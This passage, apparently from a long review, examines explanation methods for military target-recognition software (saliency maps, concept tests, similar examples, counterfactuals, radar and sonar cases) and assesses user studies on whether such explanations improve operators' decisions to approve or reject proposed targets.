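In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues argue that existing methods fall short because they do not show which feature of a highlighted area influenced the label. A red patch over the rear of a truck, for example, could reflect the canvas cover, the outline or the heat there. The researchers work for the weapons maker Raytheon, now RTX, and have in mind an analyst who checks targets proposed by software and knows aircraft but not machine learning. They say this analyst would prefer explanations that mention wings and engines rather than pixels. That preference is plausible, but the paper reports no test with analysts.

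In one method, TCAV, people first collect pictures of a part, such as a hundred pictures of canvas covers, and a set of random pictures. The software records the network's internal values for each picture and finds the direction in those values that separates the two sets. It then calculates whether moving a truck image's internal values in that direction would raise the "military truck" score. If it would for 90 of 100 truck images, canvas covers evidently matter to the class. The operator could see a line such as "canvas cover: strong influence".

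TCAV can find only the parts that somebody thought to collect examples of. If the network relies on the muddy road under the trucks, a list of vehicle parts will not show it. Another method, ACE, finds parts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping those to which the network responds similarly. It needs no labelled examples, but some of its groups may not match anything people have a name for.

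Stramandinoli and colleagues also built a prototype for detectors whose internals are inaccessible. They trained a substitute network to do the same job of counting aircraft engines in satellite images, and applied Grad-CAM to the substitute. Some maps highlighted the wings, tail and engines, but others highlighted a single wing or the edge of the picture. A version that counted tail fins did not seem to work at all.

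Even a good map from this prototype explains the substitute, not the original detector. The two networks can give the same answer for different reasons, just as one person may recognise an aircraft by its tail and another by its engines. The paper's description also suggests that the substitute learned from the dataset's labels and not from the original detector's answers. If so, it would not even reproduce that detector's mistakes.

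A longer-term proposal, "semantic alignment", would link the network's internal features to a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "a tank has a turret". The software could then explain a detection in the operator's own terms. This is still only a concept, and a human expert currently has to choose the relevant facts from the graph. Because the graph links tanks to turrets, the software could also mention a turret whenever it labels something a tank, so it would have to check each time that the turret really influenced the label.

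### Similar past examples

Software can explain a detection by showing the operator pictures it was trained on, instead of highlighting parts of the image. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues call this instance-based explanation in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*. The simplest version takes the list of numbers that the network computes internally for the detection, finds the three or four training pictures with the most similar lists, and shows them to the operator with their labels. Another version, which takes more computation, estimates which training pictures had the greatest effect on the result.

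The simple version of this method needs little extra computing, and people can understand the result quickly. If the closest pictures are two trucks and two buses, the operator has good reason to look again.

But the search returns matches even when nothing similar exists. For the combine harvester it would return trucks, and showing images of military trucks beside the harvester might make the wrong label more convincing. The display should therefore also show how far the object is from its closest match, which software can also use to flag unfamiliar objects.

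The pictures may also mislead the operator. If they all show the same desert light, the operator may think the network matched the light when it matched the shape. If somebody mislabelled a training picture, the display will present the error as supporting evidence.

### Why "truck" and not "bus"

An operator deciding between two labels needs to know what distinguishes them. A map for "truck" and a map for "bus" may both cover the whole vehicle, because its size and wheels support both labels. Subtracting one map from the other removes what they share and leaves, for example, the side of the vehicle, where a bus would have windows.

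Petsiuk and colleagues compared the maps for "microwave" and "television" after a detector labelled a television a microwave. The difference between the maps showed that the surroundings had caused the mistake. The researchers knew the correct class. An operator does not, but a display could compare the detector's two highest-scoring classes instead. The second map would take almost no extra computation, since D-RISE can score the same 5,000 runs against both classes. If neither class is correct, the comparison only explains why the detector scored one wrong class above another.

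A counterfactual explanation changes the image until the label changes. StylEx, which Stramandinoli and colleagues also review, trains a network to generate the altered pictures, so the operator might see the same vehicle with a row of windows and the label "bus". The network may change a feature that has no obvious name, or draw a vehicle that does not exist. A generated picture on a weapon's screen would have to look unmistakably different from sensor data.

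The more recent *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) applies counterfactuals specifically to misclassified images, and scores a map higher if the area it marks is small but strongly affects the prediction. A small area is easier for an operator to check, but if the network relied on the vehicle's whole outline, a small map would mislead the operator about how it reached its answer.

### Text from vision-language models

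A vision-language model takes an image and a question and generates an answer word by word. If the question is why a vehicle is a military truck, the answer might be that the vehicle has a canvas cover and high ground clearance. These answers are the easiest to read of all the explanations here, and perhaps the easiest to believe.

If the detector and the language model are separate systems, the language model receives the picture and the label and produces a reason that fits them, so the sentence does not describe the detector's calculation. Even if one model does both jobs, the sentence is another output, and nothing guarantees that the features it names led to the label.

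An engineer can check an explanation that cites a truck's canvas cover by hiding the cover in the image and running the detector again. If the truck score stays at 0.57, the cover was probably not needed. It may still have mattered, because a detector that recognises trucks by either the cover or the wheels will give the same score when only one is missing. A proper check has to hide the features both separately and together.

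*Saliency-R1* (2026) does something similar for the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It maps the pixels that most influenced the model's text, removes them, and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. On one set of captioned photographs, its maps did about 5% better than the next best method when 5% of the pixels were removed. The test used ordinary pictures and measures whether the highlighted pixels affected the words, not whether the words correctly describe how a separate target detector works.

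### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would consider relevant, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed. People easily confuse the two. *Explaining What Machines See*, a 2025 survey of explanation methods for detectors, counts smooth maps that resemble human explanations as an advantage of random masking. This resemblance makes the maps plausible, but if the network has learned to recognise trucks by the road, a faithful map would highlight the road and look wrong.

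Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed how poorly a saliency map can reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's internal weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed everything it had learned. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely as a result. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on correct labels.

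Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps for the ruined network as for the intact one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network, and its maps largely trace the picture's edges. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar images. An operator who saw a truck's outline light up would naturally take it as evidence that the software had recognised the truck.

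The way people display a map can also hide the failure. After researchers randomised much of a network, a map made with a method called integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, although its positive and negative values were scrambled. A display that shows only the size of each value, without its sign, would conceal the scrambling.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images used. When the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, even Guided Backpropagation passed. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore still be useful on others. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since its map can change with the network and still highlight the wrong region.

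The choice of detector may matter more than the choice of explanation method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four gradient methods on three detectors and rated the maps by eye. All four did well with EfficientDet-D0, the most modern of the three. Guided Backpropagation did badly with Faster R-CNN, where the randomised network produced a checkerboard pattern. Guided Backpropagation normally discards negative values at a component that EfficientDet lacks, so with EfficientDet it behaves like a plain gradient. The ratings cover only 15 images and are partly subjective. The paper is also inconsistent: according to its text every method passes, but according to two captions Faster R-CNN fails. A force that changes its detector should still repeat the tests, even if it keeps the same explanation software.

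Deletion and insertion tests measure faithfulness more directly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used them to assess the predecessor of D-RISE. In a deletion test, software removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and records the detector's score each time. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. The result is the average height of the curve:

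area = (1/d) Σ c(i)

where c(i) is the score after step i and d is the number of steps. If removing a quarter of the pixels at a time gives scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, the area is about 0.11. A random order that gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 has an area of about 0.43, so the map is much better than chance.

In the YOLOv3 experiments, D-RISE had a deletion area (lower is better) of 0.044, compared with 0.046 for plain gradients and 0.076 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion area (higher is better) was 0.56, compared with 0.46 for gradients and 0.41 for Grad-CAM. Its advantage over gradients is therefore tiny on deletion and substantial on insertion. The tests also favor D-RISE, because it makes its maps by hiding pixels and the tests score maps in much the same way.

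The tests have a further problem, which is what to put in place of the removed pixels. A truck with a black square on it looks like nothing in the training set, so its score may fall because the picture is strange and not because the hidden part was important. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect with breast scans and a type of network called a transformer. Lower figures are better:

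| What replaced the removed region | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Nothing (the network skipped the region) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The best methods did hardly better than a random order when regions were covered with black patches, but clearly better when the network skipped those regions. A supplier who tested only with black patches might therefore conclude that a good map was worthless. The ranking of the two leading methods also depended on how regions were removed. Skipping regions is a cleaner test, but it works only with transformers. The network in this study classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the rankings may differ for a more accurate network.

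Researchers had not settled on a standard by late 2026. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements, which gives a single figure but hides any disagreement between them. In tests on networks that outline objects, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that hiding regions gave the best deletion results, while gradients were faster and more stable. Insertion tests tended to favour broad maps, so the paper does not rank methods by insertion alone. Møller and colleagues train their network to do well on these curves, so good results on them are partly a product of the training, although their method also did well on other measures. They describe the verification of such maps as an open research question.

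Different tests can rank explanation methods differently, and the method that scores best may not be the one that helps people most. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 166 participants, Guided Backpropagation did best on the mathematical measures, although it had failed Adebayo's checks. Participants found Grad-CAM the most useful. Anyone who calls an explanation "faithful" therefore has to name the test, what replaced the removed pixels, and the detector.

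### Radar, infrared and sonar targets

Radar images are harder to explain than photographs because few people can read them. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that an aircraft collects as it flies past. A vehicle appears as a group of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the radar beam could not reach. The shadow can reveal the vehicle's height and shape, so a classifier may reasonably use it.

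Bauer and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States applied nine saliency methods to six networks that recognise military vehicles, producing 54 maps for each radar image. The images came from SAMPLE, a dataset covering ten vehicle types. The networks were trained on simulated images and correctly identified between 87% and 94% of the real ones.

The maps sometimes agreed. With the largest network, all nine methods highlighted the same bright point at the tip of one cargo truck. But the maps' measured quality depended heavily on the combination of method and network. Most methods gave relatively unfaithful maps for a small network called MnasNet, while one method gave much more faithful ones. Bauer and colleagues found no method that was best for every network, and they advise using several methods and measures. An engineer can follow that advice before deployment, but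 an operator cannot compare 54 maps.

Integrated gradients scores each pixel by multiplying its influence by the difference between its brightness and that of a reference image. If the reference is black, the black pixels of a radar shadow score zero, however much the network relies on them. A map in which the shadow scores zero may therefore only reflect the choice of reference.

Bauer and colleagues suggest three methods they consider better suited to shadows. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness, which would also give zero for a truly black pixel unless the software has rescaled the image first.

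Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAHD*, designed a recogniser that produces its explanation as part of the classification. It treats each pixel of a radar image as a point connected to its eight neighbours, and a graph neural network passes information between them. The recogniser traces the points that contributed most back to the image, colours them red, and lists the most probable classes. On MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle, it classified 99.2% of the images correctly.

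The red pixels lay mainly on the vehicle and its shadow when the classifier was right, but were often scattered over the background when it was wrong. Wijeratne and colleagues therefore advise commanders to consider the influence of the background when the classifier is wrong, but commanders do not know when it is wrong. The scattered pattern can serve as a warning only if it is rare among correct answers, and the paper gives no figure for this. If the pattern appeared with every wrong answer and 5% of right ones, then among 10,000 vehicles it would flag 80 wrong answers and 496 right ones, so about six in seven warnings would be false.

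The class list may help more than the map. In both errors shown, the correct vehicle ranked second. In one, the software labelled a T-72 tank as a BRDM-2, a lighter armoured vehicle, by 26.6% to 25.4%. Seeing such close scores would probably make an operator cautious even without a map.

With two sensors, an explanation can also show which one a detection depended on. If a detector combines colour and infrared video, an engineer can blank out each in turn. Suppose the truck score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without infrared and stays at 0.9 without colour. The detection depends on heat, so the operator should be careful on a hot afternoon when the road is as warm as the truck. *From transparency to trust* (2026) describes a doctoral project at Tilburg University that plans to develop an explanation method for combined colour and infrared video, ask people in defence what they expect from explanations,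 and test whether explanations cause over-reliance when the detector's reliability changes. The project has not yet published results from the last two parts.

As with radar, an overlay on a sonar image cannot explain much if the user cannot interpret the image. *On Object Detection and Explainability with Sonar Imagery*, a paper from a civilian project for a boat that cuts water weeds, found that cleaning up the images first improved detection and could make the explanation clearer to users. In mine hunting, Arhant (2024) discussed saliency maps and uncertainty estimates as ways to find biases in software that classifies the seabed, in a talk at Belgium's Royal Military Academy titled *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users*.

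Only one of the target-recognition projects described here has reported tests with operators. Richard, Habonneau and colleagues, in *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), compared several saliency methods on sonar images of possible mines, then had operators classify the images with different levels of assistance. The saliency maps made the operators slower and no more accurate, although half of the operators saw some use in the maps.

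## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

In some experiments, explanations helped people make better decisions. In others, such as the one with mine-hunting operators, they did not improve accuracy, and in some they made decisions worse. Comparing these results requires a clear definition of improvement.

### What counts as an improvement

An operator who approves every target the software proposes is exactly as accurate as the software. Rejecting a wrong proposal adds one correct decision, and rejecting a correct proposal takes one away. Let a be the share of proposals that are correct, w the share of wrong proposals the operator rejects, and r the share of correct proposals the operator rejects. Then

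joint accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

An operator reviewing the software's proposals achieves higher accuracy than the software alone only if w/r is greater than a/(1 − a), where w is the probability of rejecting a wrong proposal, r is the probability of rejecting a correct one, and a is the software's accuracy. If the software is right 90% of the time, the operator must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a correct one. At 99% the factor is 99, so more accurate software is harder for an operator to improve on.

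An explanation that only makes operators more suspicious does not help. If 90% of a system's proposals are correct, an operator who rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones reaches a joint accuracy of 88.5% with the system. If an explanation doubles both rejection rates, joint accuracy falls to 87%.

Joint accuracy can rise while the operator approves more attacks on the wrong objects. Suppose the software makes 90 correct proposals and 10 wrong ones. Without explanations, the operator rejects 9 of the correct ones and 6 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the operator becomes more trusting and rejects only 4 of each. Correct decisions rise from 87 to 90, but wrong attacks also rise, from 4 to 6.

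For a weapon, the better test of explanations is whether they help operators reject more wrong proposals without also rejecting more correct ones. Ideally, the operator and the software together should also be more accurate than either alone. But a force may accept slightly lower joint accuracy if the operator's rejections prevent attacks on the wrong objects.

### Why trust and satisfaction are poor measures

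People's opinions of an explanation are much easier to measure than its effect on their decisions, and the two can differ. Kares and colleagues tested three kinds of saliency map and found that Grad-CAM improved participants' ability to judge a classifier the most. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the maps, so a designer who had only the questionnaires would have seen no reason to choose Grad-CAM.

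People may also like an explanation that doesn't help them. Half of the mine-hunting operators saw some use in the maps, even though the maps slowed them down. If the researchers had asked only for opinions, the maps would have looked moderately successful. They also measured the probability of classification, the probability of a false alarm and the time taken, according to *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, a related paper on sonar images.

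In *From Transparency to Agency*, a University of Oklahoma dissertation, Hogue compared two systems for finding camouflaged objects, one with interactive explanations and one without. The 150 participants did detection tasks and then answered questions about their understanding and trust. The explanations made the system seem more interactive but did not significantly improve understanding, and they raised trust only modestly. Participants understood well what the system could do but were only moderately willing to rely on it.

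Hogue calls this an "understanding–trust gap" and proposes to narrow it by letting users select a region of interest and adjust the detector's sensitivity. But moderate reliance is a problem only if the system is accurate enough to justify more. If it often misses camouflaged objects, people who understand it well should hesitate to rely on it. Users who adjust the sensitivity to get more marks may also search less carefully, a risk that Monfort and colleagues identified with tank icons. Hogue has built a prototype with these controls but has not yet tested whether they help.

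A sound experiment measures both opinions and performance. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) does this in a spaceflight simulator, comparing how different types of explanation affect performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference.

### What 68 studies of saliency maps found

The broadest evidence comes from *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a systematic review of 68 user studies from 52 publications. All of the studies measured how saliency maps affected people's performance on image tasks, and the review excluded studies that only asked for opinions.

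Of the 68 studies, 47 compared the maps with a condition without explanations. Maps brought some benefit in 55% of these, made no difference on some measure in 70%, and did some harm in 30%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another.

These figures count a small benefit the same as a large one, so they don't give the odds that a map will help. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and Weiß, 2020) found that maps helped people learn some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting the network's output for new images. Müller lists this study among those in which maps helped. Only 53% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of human performance, so some of the benefits may be due to chance.

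The task made more difference than the kind of map. In some studies people had to judge the software, for instance by predicting its answer or deciding whether it relied on the wrong feature. In others they had to judge the image, for instance by naming a bird or diagnosing a disease. Maps helped more often with judging the software:

| What people had to do | Effect of the maps | Nearest job in a military force |
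| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that the software relies on a wrong feature | Usually helped | Testing a detector before use |
| Understand why it confuses two similar classes | Did not help | Working out why it mistakes buses for trucks |
| Classify everyday objects | No convincing benefit | Identifying a target in clear view |
| Classify difficult images | Usually no benefit, sometimes harm | Identifying a blurred or distant target |
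| Learn to tell similar classes apart, with maps as feedback | Helped | Training in vehicle recognition |

The right-hand column is only an analogy. None of the studies behind the table involved an operator approving an attack.

The effect of the maps also depended on whether the software was right. When people judged the software, maps helped mainly when it was wrong, because people could tell from a red patch on the background that it had failed on a picture they themselves found easy. When people judged the image, maps helped only when the software was right, because the maps pointed to the features that mattered only in those cases. The second pattern is worse for a weapon operator, who most needs help when the software is wrong.

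In Sayres and colleagues (2019), one of the medical studies in the review, saliency maps made physicians more accurate when disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. In signal detection terms, this looks at least partly like a shift in criterion, since the physicians became more willing to diagnose disease. Where targets are rare, a similar shift could easily do more harm than good.

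Maps can also lead people to doubt the wrong predictions. In a study by Cau and colleagues (2023), people shown maps agreed more often with low-confidence predictions and less often with high-confidence ones than people without explanations. A confidence score did not have this drawback. A well-calibrated score is probably a better guide than a map to which detections the operator should question, although in some studies adding maps to a score brought a further benefit.

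Few of the studies found that people using maps outperformed the software alone. Most found no advantage or had mixed results. In some of the studies where people did outperform the software, they did equally well with distorted maps or no maps, so the improvement came from the people rather than the explanations.

The review does not cover detection tasks, which most resemble an operator's search for targets. Müller excluded these studies because they compared people who had both the software and its maps with people who had neither, so any benefit could have come from the software's answer alone. Müller expects maps to suit detection better than classification, since a map shows where something is, but this has not been tested.

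### An experiment with faulty baggage screening

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, compared two kinds of explanation when detection software makes errors. They recruited volunteers online in the United States and analysed the results of 280. Each volunteer used the software to help screen X-ray images of 39 bags for knives, guns and similar objects.

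The software was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three, and right about the last 24. The three errors were false alarms for half of the participants and missed objects for the other half. Participants first said whether they agreed with the software. They could then accept its answer, give their own, or open the bag, which revealed the contents but took ten seconds. They earned 15 cents for each correct answer.

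One group of participants saw saliency maps, another saw two similar objects from the training images, and a control group received no explanation. When the software made its three errors, the map group agreed with it less than the examples group did and made more accurate decisions. The examples group's odds of a correct decision were about a quarter of the map group's (an odds ratio of 0.255). If the map group had been right about 90% of the bags the software got wrong, for instance, the examples group would have been right about roughly 70%.

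The examples probably misled people because the software took them only from the class it had named. When it labelled a harmless object a knife, the display showed two real knives. Participants who saw examples for every bag also agreed with the software more often overall than those who saw maps for every bag or no explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies in which examples helped had shown pictures from several classes, so that people could compare them.

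The experiment doesn't show that maps are better than no explanation. Among people who were always given their group's explanation, if it had one, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between maps, examples and no explanation (p = 0.09 for maps against no explanation). The kind of explanation also had no significant effect on how far agreement fell when the errors occurred. The maps may have helped people catch the errors, or the examples may have stopped them from doing so.

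Most participants probably saw no visual explanation for the bags the software got wrong. When the software missed an object, it gave only a sentence saying that it had found nothing. One version of the experiment also offered explanations only for difficult bags, and all three bags the software got wrong were easy. Only about a third of the people assigned to explanations could therefore have seen a map or examples for one of these bags. Either the effect on that third was large, or the explanations for earlier bags had already influenced how people treated later ones.

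The experiment also made the errors easier to catch than they would be in combat. Wang and colleagues chose faulty bags that untrained people could judge for themselves, and in a pilot study people without the software were right 91.3% of the time. They removed one participant who had accepted all three wrong answers because they concluded that this person had misunderstood the task or was not paying attention. Removing one person hardly changes the result, but the experiment was designed to study whether people accept wrong answers.

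People who received explanations only when they asked for them had more confidence in the software and found it more dependable than people who received one for every bag, but their decisions were no more accurate. If operators prefer explanations on request, that suggests they would find them less annoying, but it doesn't suggest they would make fewer mistakes.

### A small gain in cluttered pictures

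In *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Vasu, Hu and colleagues tested saliency maps on a different task, image search. They gave 476 online workers a picture of an object, such as a fork, and asked them to find at least 12 more pictures containing the same kind of object in an archive of about 123,000. The software suggested pictures, the workers marked each one right or wrong, and the software used their answers to improve its next suggestions. Each worker did the task twice, with a different object each time, once with saliency maps and once without.

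| Pictures searched | Found with maps | Found without maps | Gain | p | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluttered scenes | 18.9 | 17.7 | 6.5% | 0.09 | 33.6% |
| Small objects | 18.6 | 17.9 | 3.9% | 0.18 | 27.3% |

(The gains are adjusted for the number of searches of each type, so they differ slightly from what the raw counts would give.)

The 6.5% gain counts as statistically significant only because Vasu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. They also chose the kinds of object after a pilot study suggested where maps would help most. There was essentially no gain in uncluttered pictures. In cluttered pictures, the gain came almost entirely from small objects, which people found 9% more often with maps, compared with 1% for large objects.

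The extra time matters more than the significance threshold. In cluttered scenes, workers spent 589 seconds on a search with maps and 441 seconds without. They found about 2.4 correct pictures a minute without maps and 1.9 with them, about 20% fewer. Given another two and a half minutes, workers without maps might have found just as many as those with them. An analyst searching an archive may be willing to wait that long, but an operator watching a moving truck often is not.

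The workers' opinions were again of little use as a guide. In the questionnaires, 83% agreed that the maps helped them understand how the system "thinks". Although 58% agreed that they would want to do the task again with maps, 60% also agreed with the opposite statement.

### Why the results conflict

Researchers have proposed several reasons for these mixed results. Fok and Weld (2023), in a review that Müller discusses, suggest that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the software's answer. The effort of verifying also matters, because an operator can always ignore the explanation and identify the vehicle from the image.

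Suppose that identifying a vehicle takes T seconds, reading the explanation takes t seconds, and the explanation settles the matter in a share s of cases. In the remaining cases the operator has to do the whole task anyway. Reading the explanation saves time only if

t < s × T

If an operator takes six seconds to identify a vehicle and two to read the explanation, the explanation saves time on average only if it settles more than a third of cases. A heatmap that highlights the road behind a truck can settle a case at a glance, because the road has nothing to do with whether the vehicle is military. A heatmap that highlights the whole truck settles almost nothing, and the operator has lost two seconds and still has to look at the vehicle to decide whether it is a bus.

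This account fits much of the evidence. Maps help people notice when software relies on the wrong part of an image, because the map shows this directly. They do not help when the software has to distinguish two similar species of fox, because it relies on the same parts of the animal whichever species it names. The account also fits the mine hunters' slower work. In cluttered pictures, a map saves people from searching for the object, such as a fork on a crowded table. The retrieval experiment fits less well, because its users found more but took longer. The maps may have improved their checking, but they did not speed it up.

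The view that explanations help only when people can check them does not account for two findings. First, people who saw explanation maps as feedback while learning to tell similar classes apart did better in a later test. They used the maps to learn where to look, not to verify anything. Second, some explanations did harm, whereas this view predicts only that an explanation people cannot check will be useless.

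The harm is consistent with explanations persuading people whether or not the software is right. In several studies in Müller's review, maps made people agree with the software more without making them more accurate. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed, easily interpreted maps could lead people to agree with right and wrong predictions alike. The two knives beside a harmless object in the baggage experiment had the same effect.

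Explanations do not always persuade people to agree with the software. In the baggage experiment, people given maps agreed with it no more often than people given no explanation, and people in Cau's study agreed less with confident predictions. Whether an explanation persuades seems to depend on whether it can ever look wrong. Examples drawn only from the predicted class nearly always seem to support the prediction, while a map can highlight an irrelevant part of the image.

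Evidence is split on whether the explanations tested were badly designed, as defenders of explanations sometimes argue. More accurate highlighting made little difference in the studies Müller reviewed. When Chu and colleagues had people guess ages from faces, for example, distorted highlighting worked as well as normal highlighting. Müller thinks this is because the tasks did not depend on location. But in a simulated quality inspection, where people needed to know where a fault was, they performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanations.

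Changing what the explanation contains seems to help more. Every study in the review that combined maps with information about what the software had perceived in the highlighted area found the combination more helpful than a plain map. A target display, for example, might highlight the rear of a truck and add the label "canvas cover". These results probably overstate the benefit, since researchers often design such studies to show off a new method, and few compared the two under conditions that favored neither.

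The other version of this defence, that researchers tested the wrong people, has less support. Maps did not usually help doctors with medical images, and they did not help the mine-hunting operators with sonar. AI experts benefited no more from them than laypeople did when classifying everyday objects. Better study methods might also reduce the number of reported benefits. Some of the successful studies in Müller's review compared participants with random guessing. In one, the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "class 1", so participants had only the maps to go by.

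The verification account explains the most, and persuasion explains what happens when operators cannot check an explanation. They still see it, and a tidy red patch over a truck looks like a reason to believe the label. It is therefore useful for designers to ask which mistakes an explanation could reveal. A saliency map could show that the software responded to the road, a shadow or a neighbouring vehicle, but it is unlikely to show that the software has mistaken a bus for a truck. To catch that mistake, the operator needs a sharper image, the second-ranked class, or a comparison that picks out the windows.

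A map also does little to help an operator with a missed target, because the operator does not know what to ask about. In the baggage experiment, people asked for fewer explanations when the software was missing objects, probably because they had learned that the explanation would repeat a sentence they had already read.

### From volunteers to trained operators

Laypeople took part in at least 62% of the studies Müller reviewed, and another 16% gave no details but probably used laypeople too. Specialists in the subject of the images took part in only six studies (9%). About 69% of the studies used general collections of pictures that anyone can classify. Six used medical images, and one used sonar images of mines.

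Studies that found no benefit probably apply to weapon operators better than studies that found one. The lack of benefit appeared among students, online workers, doctors and sonar operators. Maps helped under narrower conditions, some of which do not hold for weapon operators. Laypeople learned from maps where to look on an unfamiliar leaf or bird, but a trained operator already knows which parts of a vehicle to examine.

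Training also doesn't reliably protect people from being misled, as the physicians' false diagnoses show, but it may change how they are misled. Wang and colleagues cite work by Nourani and colleagues in which laypeople usually overestimated the software, while people who knew the subject were more sensitive to their first impression of it. An operator may therefore ignore good explanations after a bad first week with a detector, or stop reading them after a good first week.

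Experts may need different maps from novices. In one study, more expert radiologists looking for fractures did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones. Detail made no such difference to less experienced radiologists, who did better with ordinary heat colours than with a red and blue code for "fracture" and "no fracture". This is the only study in the review that examined subject expertise, so it justifies testing displays on operators with different levels of experience, but not yet building two versions.

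It is also unclear which half of the review applies to an operator. Approving a proposed target requires a judgement about the image (is this a military truck?) and a judgement about the software (is it right this time?). Müller concedes that the line between the two is thin. She classed matching part of an image to a word as a task about the image, but classed a nearly identical task, accepting or rejecting a prediction, as one about the software. If the wording of a question shifts people's attention between the image and the software, operators might get more use out of the same map if the display showed "Is the software right?" instead of "Approve target?". Nobody seems to have tried this on a target display.

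The findings apply most directly to people whose job is to evaluate the software. Engineers interviewed in two of the studies used maps to form and test ideas about which features their software relied on. A military tester could use them the same way before a force adopts a detector. Testers also make mistakes with maps, such as settling on one apparent fault after a few examples and not looking for others, but they have time to run the detector again.

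Poor image quality also makes explanations harder for operators to use. Volunteers who look at photographs of dogs or X-rays of scissors can compare the highlighted area with an object they recognise, but an operator looking at a truck twelve pixels long often cannot, and may be unable to tell whether the red patch lies on the cargo bed or on the ground beside it. If explanations work by letting people check the system, they are likely to fail where the false boxes on radar images did, among trees and in other places where checking is hard.

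## Showing what the system will do next

A saliency map explains a label the software has already produced. An operator who supervises a weapon also has to know what it will do in the next few seconds, and an operator who launches a weapon that will act alone has to know what it may do over the next half-hour.

### Regular behaviour and foreseeable behaviour

If a weapon always attacks the hottest vehicle in its area, the same scene leads to the same choice every time. An operator who knows this rule and can see the temperatures can predict every attack, but one who thinks the weapon picks the largest vehicle will be wrong whenever a small truck with a hot engine drives past a large one that has been parked all day.

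A weapon's behaviour can also be predictable on average but hard to predict in a single attack. If a weapon broke off 10% of its attacks in tests, a commander who orders 1,000 attacks can expect it to break off about 100. But an operator watching one attack knows only that the chance is one in ten, unless they also know what makes the weapon break off.

Engineers can establish regularity by running the software many times. To measure foresight they need operators as well.

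### Asking operators to predict

In the test, an experimenter shows an operator a new scene on the display and pauses it before the weapon acts. The operator predicts what the weapon will do. The experimenter then lets the software run and compares the weapon's action with the prediction.

Scoring the test by accuracy alone can hide how well an operator predicts attacks. Suppose the weapon attacks in 20 of 100 scenes. Someone who always predicts "no attack" is right 80 times. An operator who foresees 12 of the 20 attacks, and wrongly predicts an attack in 8 other scenes, is right 84 times. The scores are close, but the operator has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 1.5, compared with zero for someone who always gives the same answer. The experimenter should also report the 8 attacks the operator did not expect, because nobody would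 have stopped them.

People may also predict what the software should do instead of what it will do. If the software makes a mistake in 10 of 100 scenes, an operator who recognises every vehicle and assumes that the software does too will predict its output correctly in 90 scenes and miss all 10 mistakes. The operator may get that score while knowing nothing about the software. A useful test therefore includes plenty of scenes in which the software makes mistakes and scores them separately.

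### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, lists what a display should show so that an operator can follow an agent. An agent here is software that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. The report adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows about a situation, to describe what the interface has to show about the machine.

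Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind that action, including the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 covers the projected outcome: the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty of the projection. For a drone following the truck from the earlier examples, the screen might read:

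| Level | Text beside the image |
| --- | --- |
| 1. State and plan | Tracking vehicle 3, military truck. Next action: attack. |
| 2. Reasoning | Vehicle 3 is inside the permitted area and has a canvas cover. Vehicle 5 is 200 m outside the area. Infrared only, colour camera off. |
| 3. Projected outcome | Dive starts in 12 s. Impact at the road junction, within 15 m. Hit the vehicle in 7 of 10 similar tests. If vehicle 3 goes out of sight, switches to the nearest other truck. |

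An operator can notice from the first row that the weapon has switched targets, and may discover from the second that somebody entered the wrong boundary. The third row lets the operator look at the junction and see a bus waiting there while the truck is still on open road.

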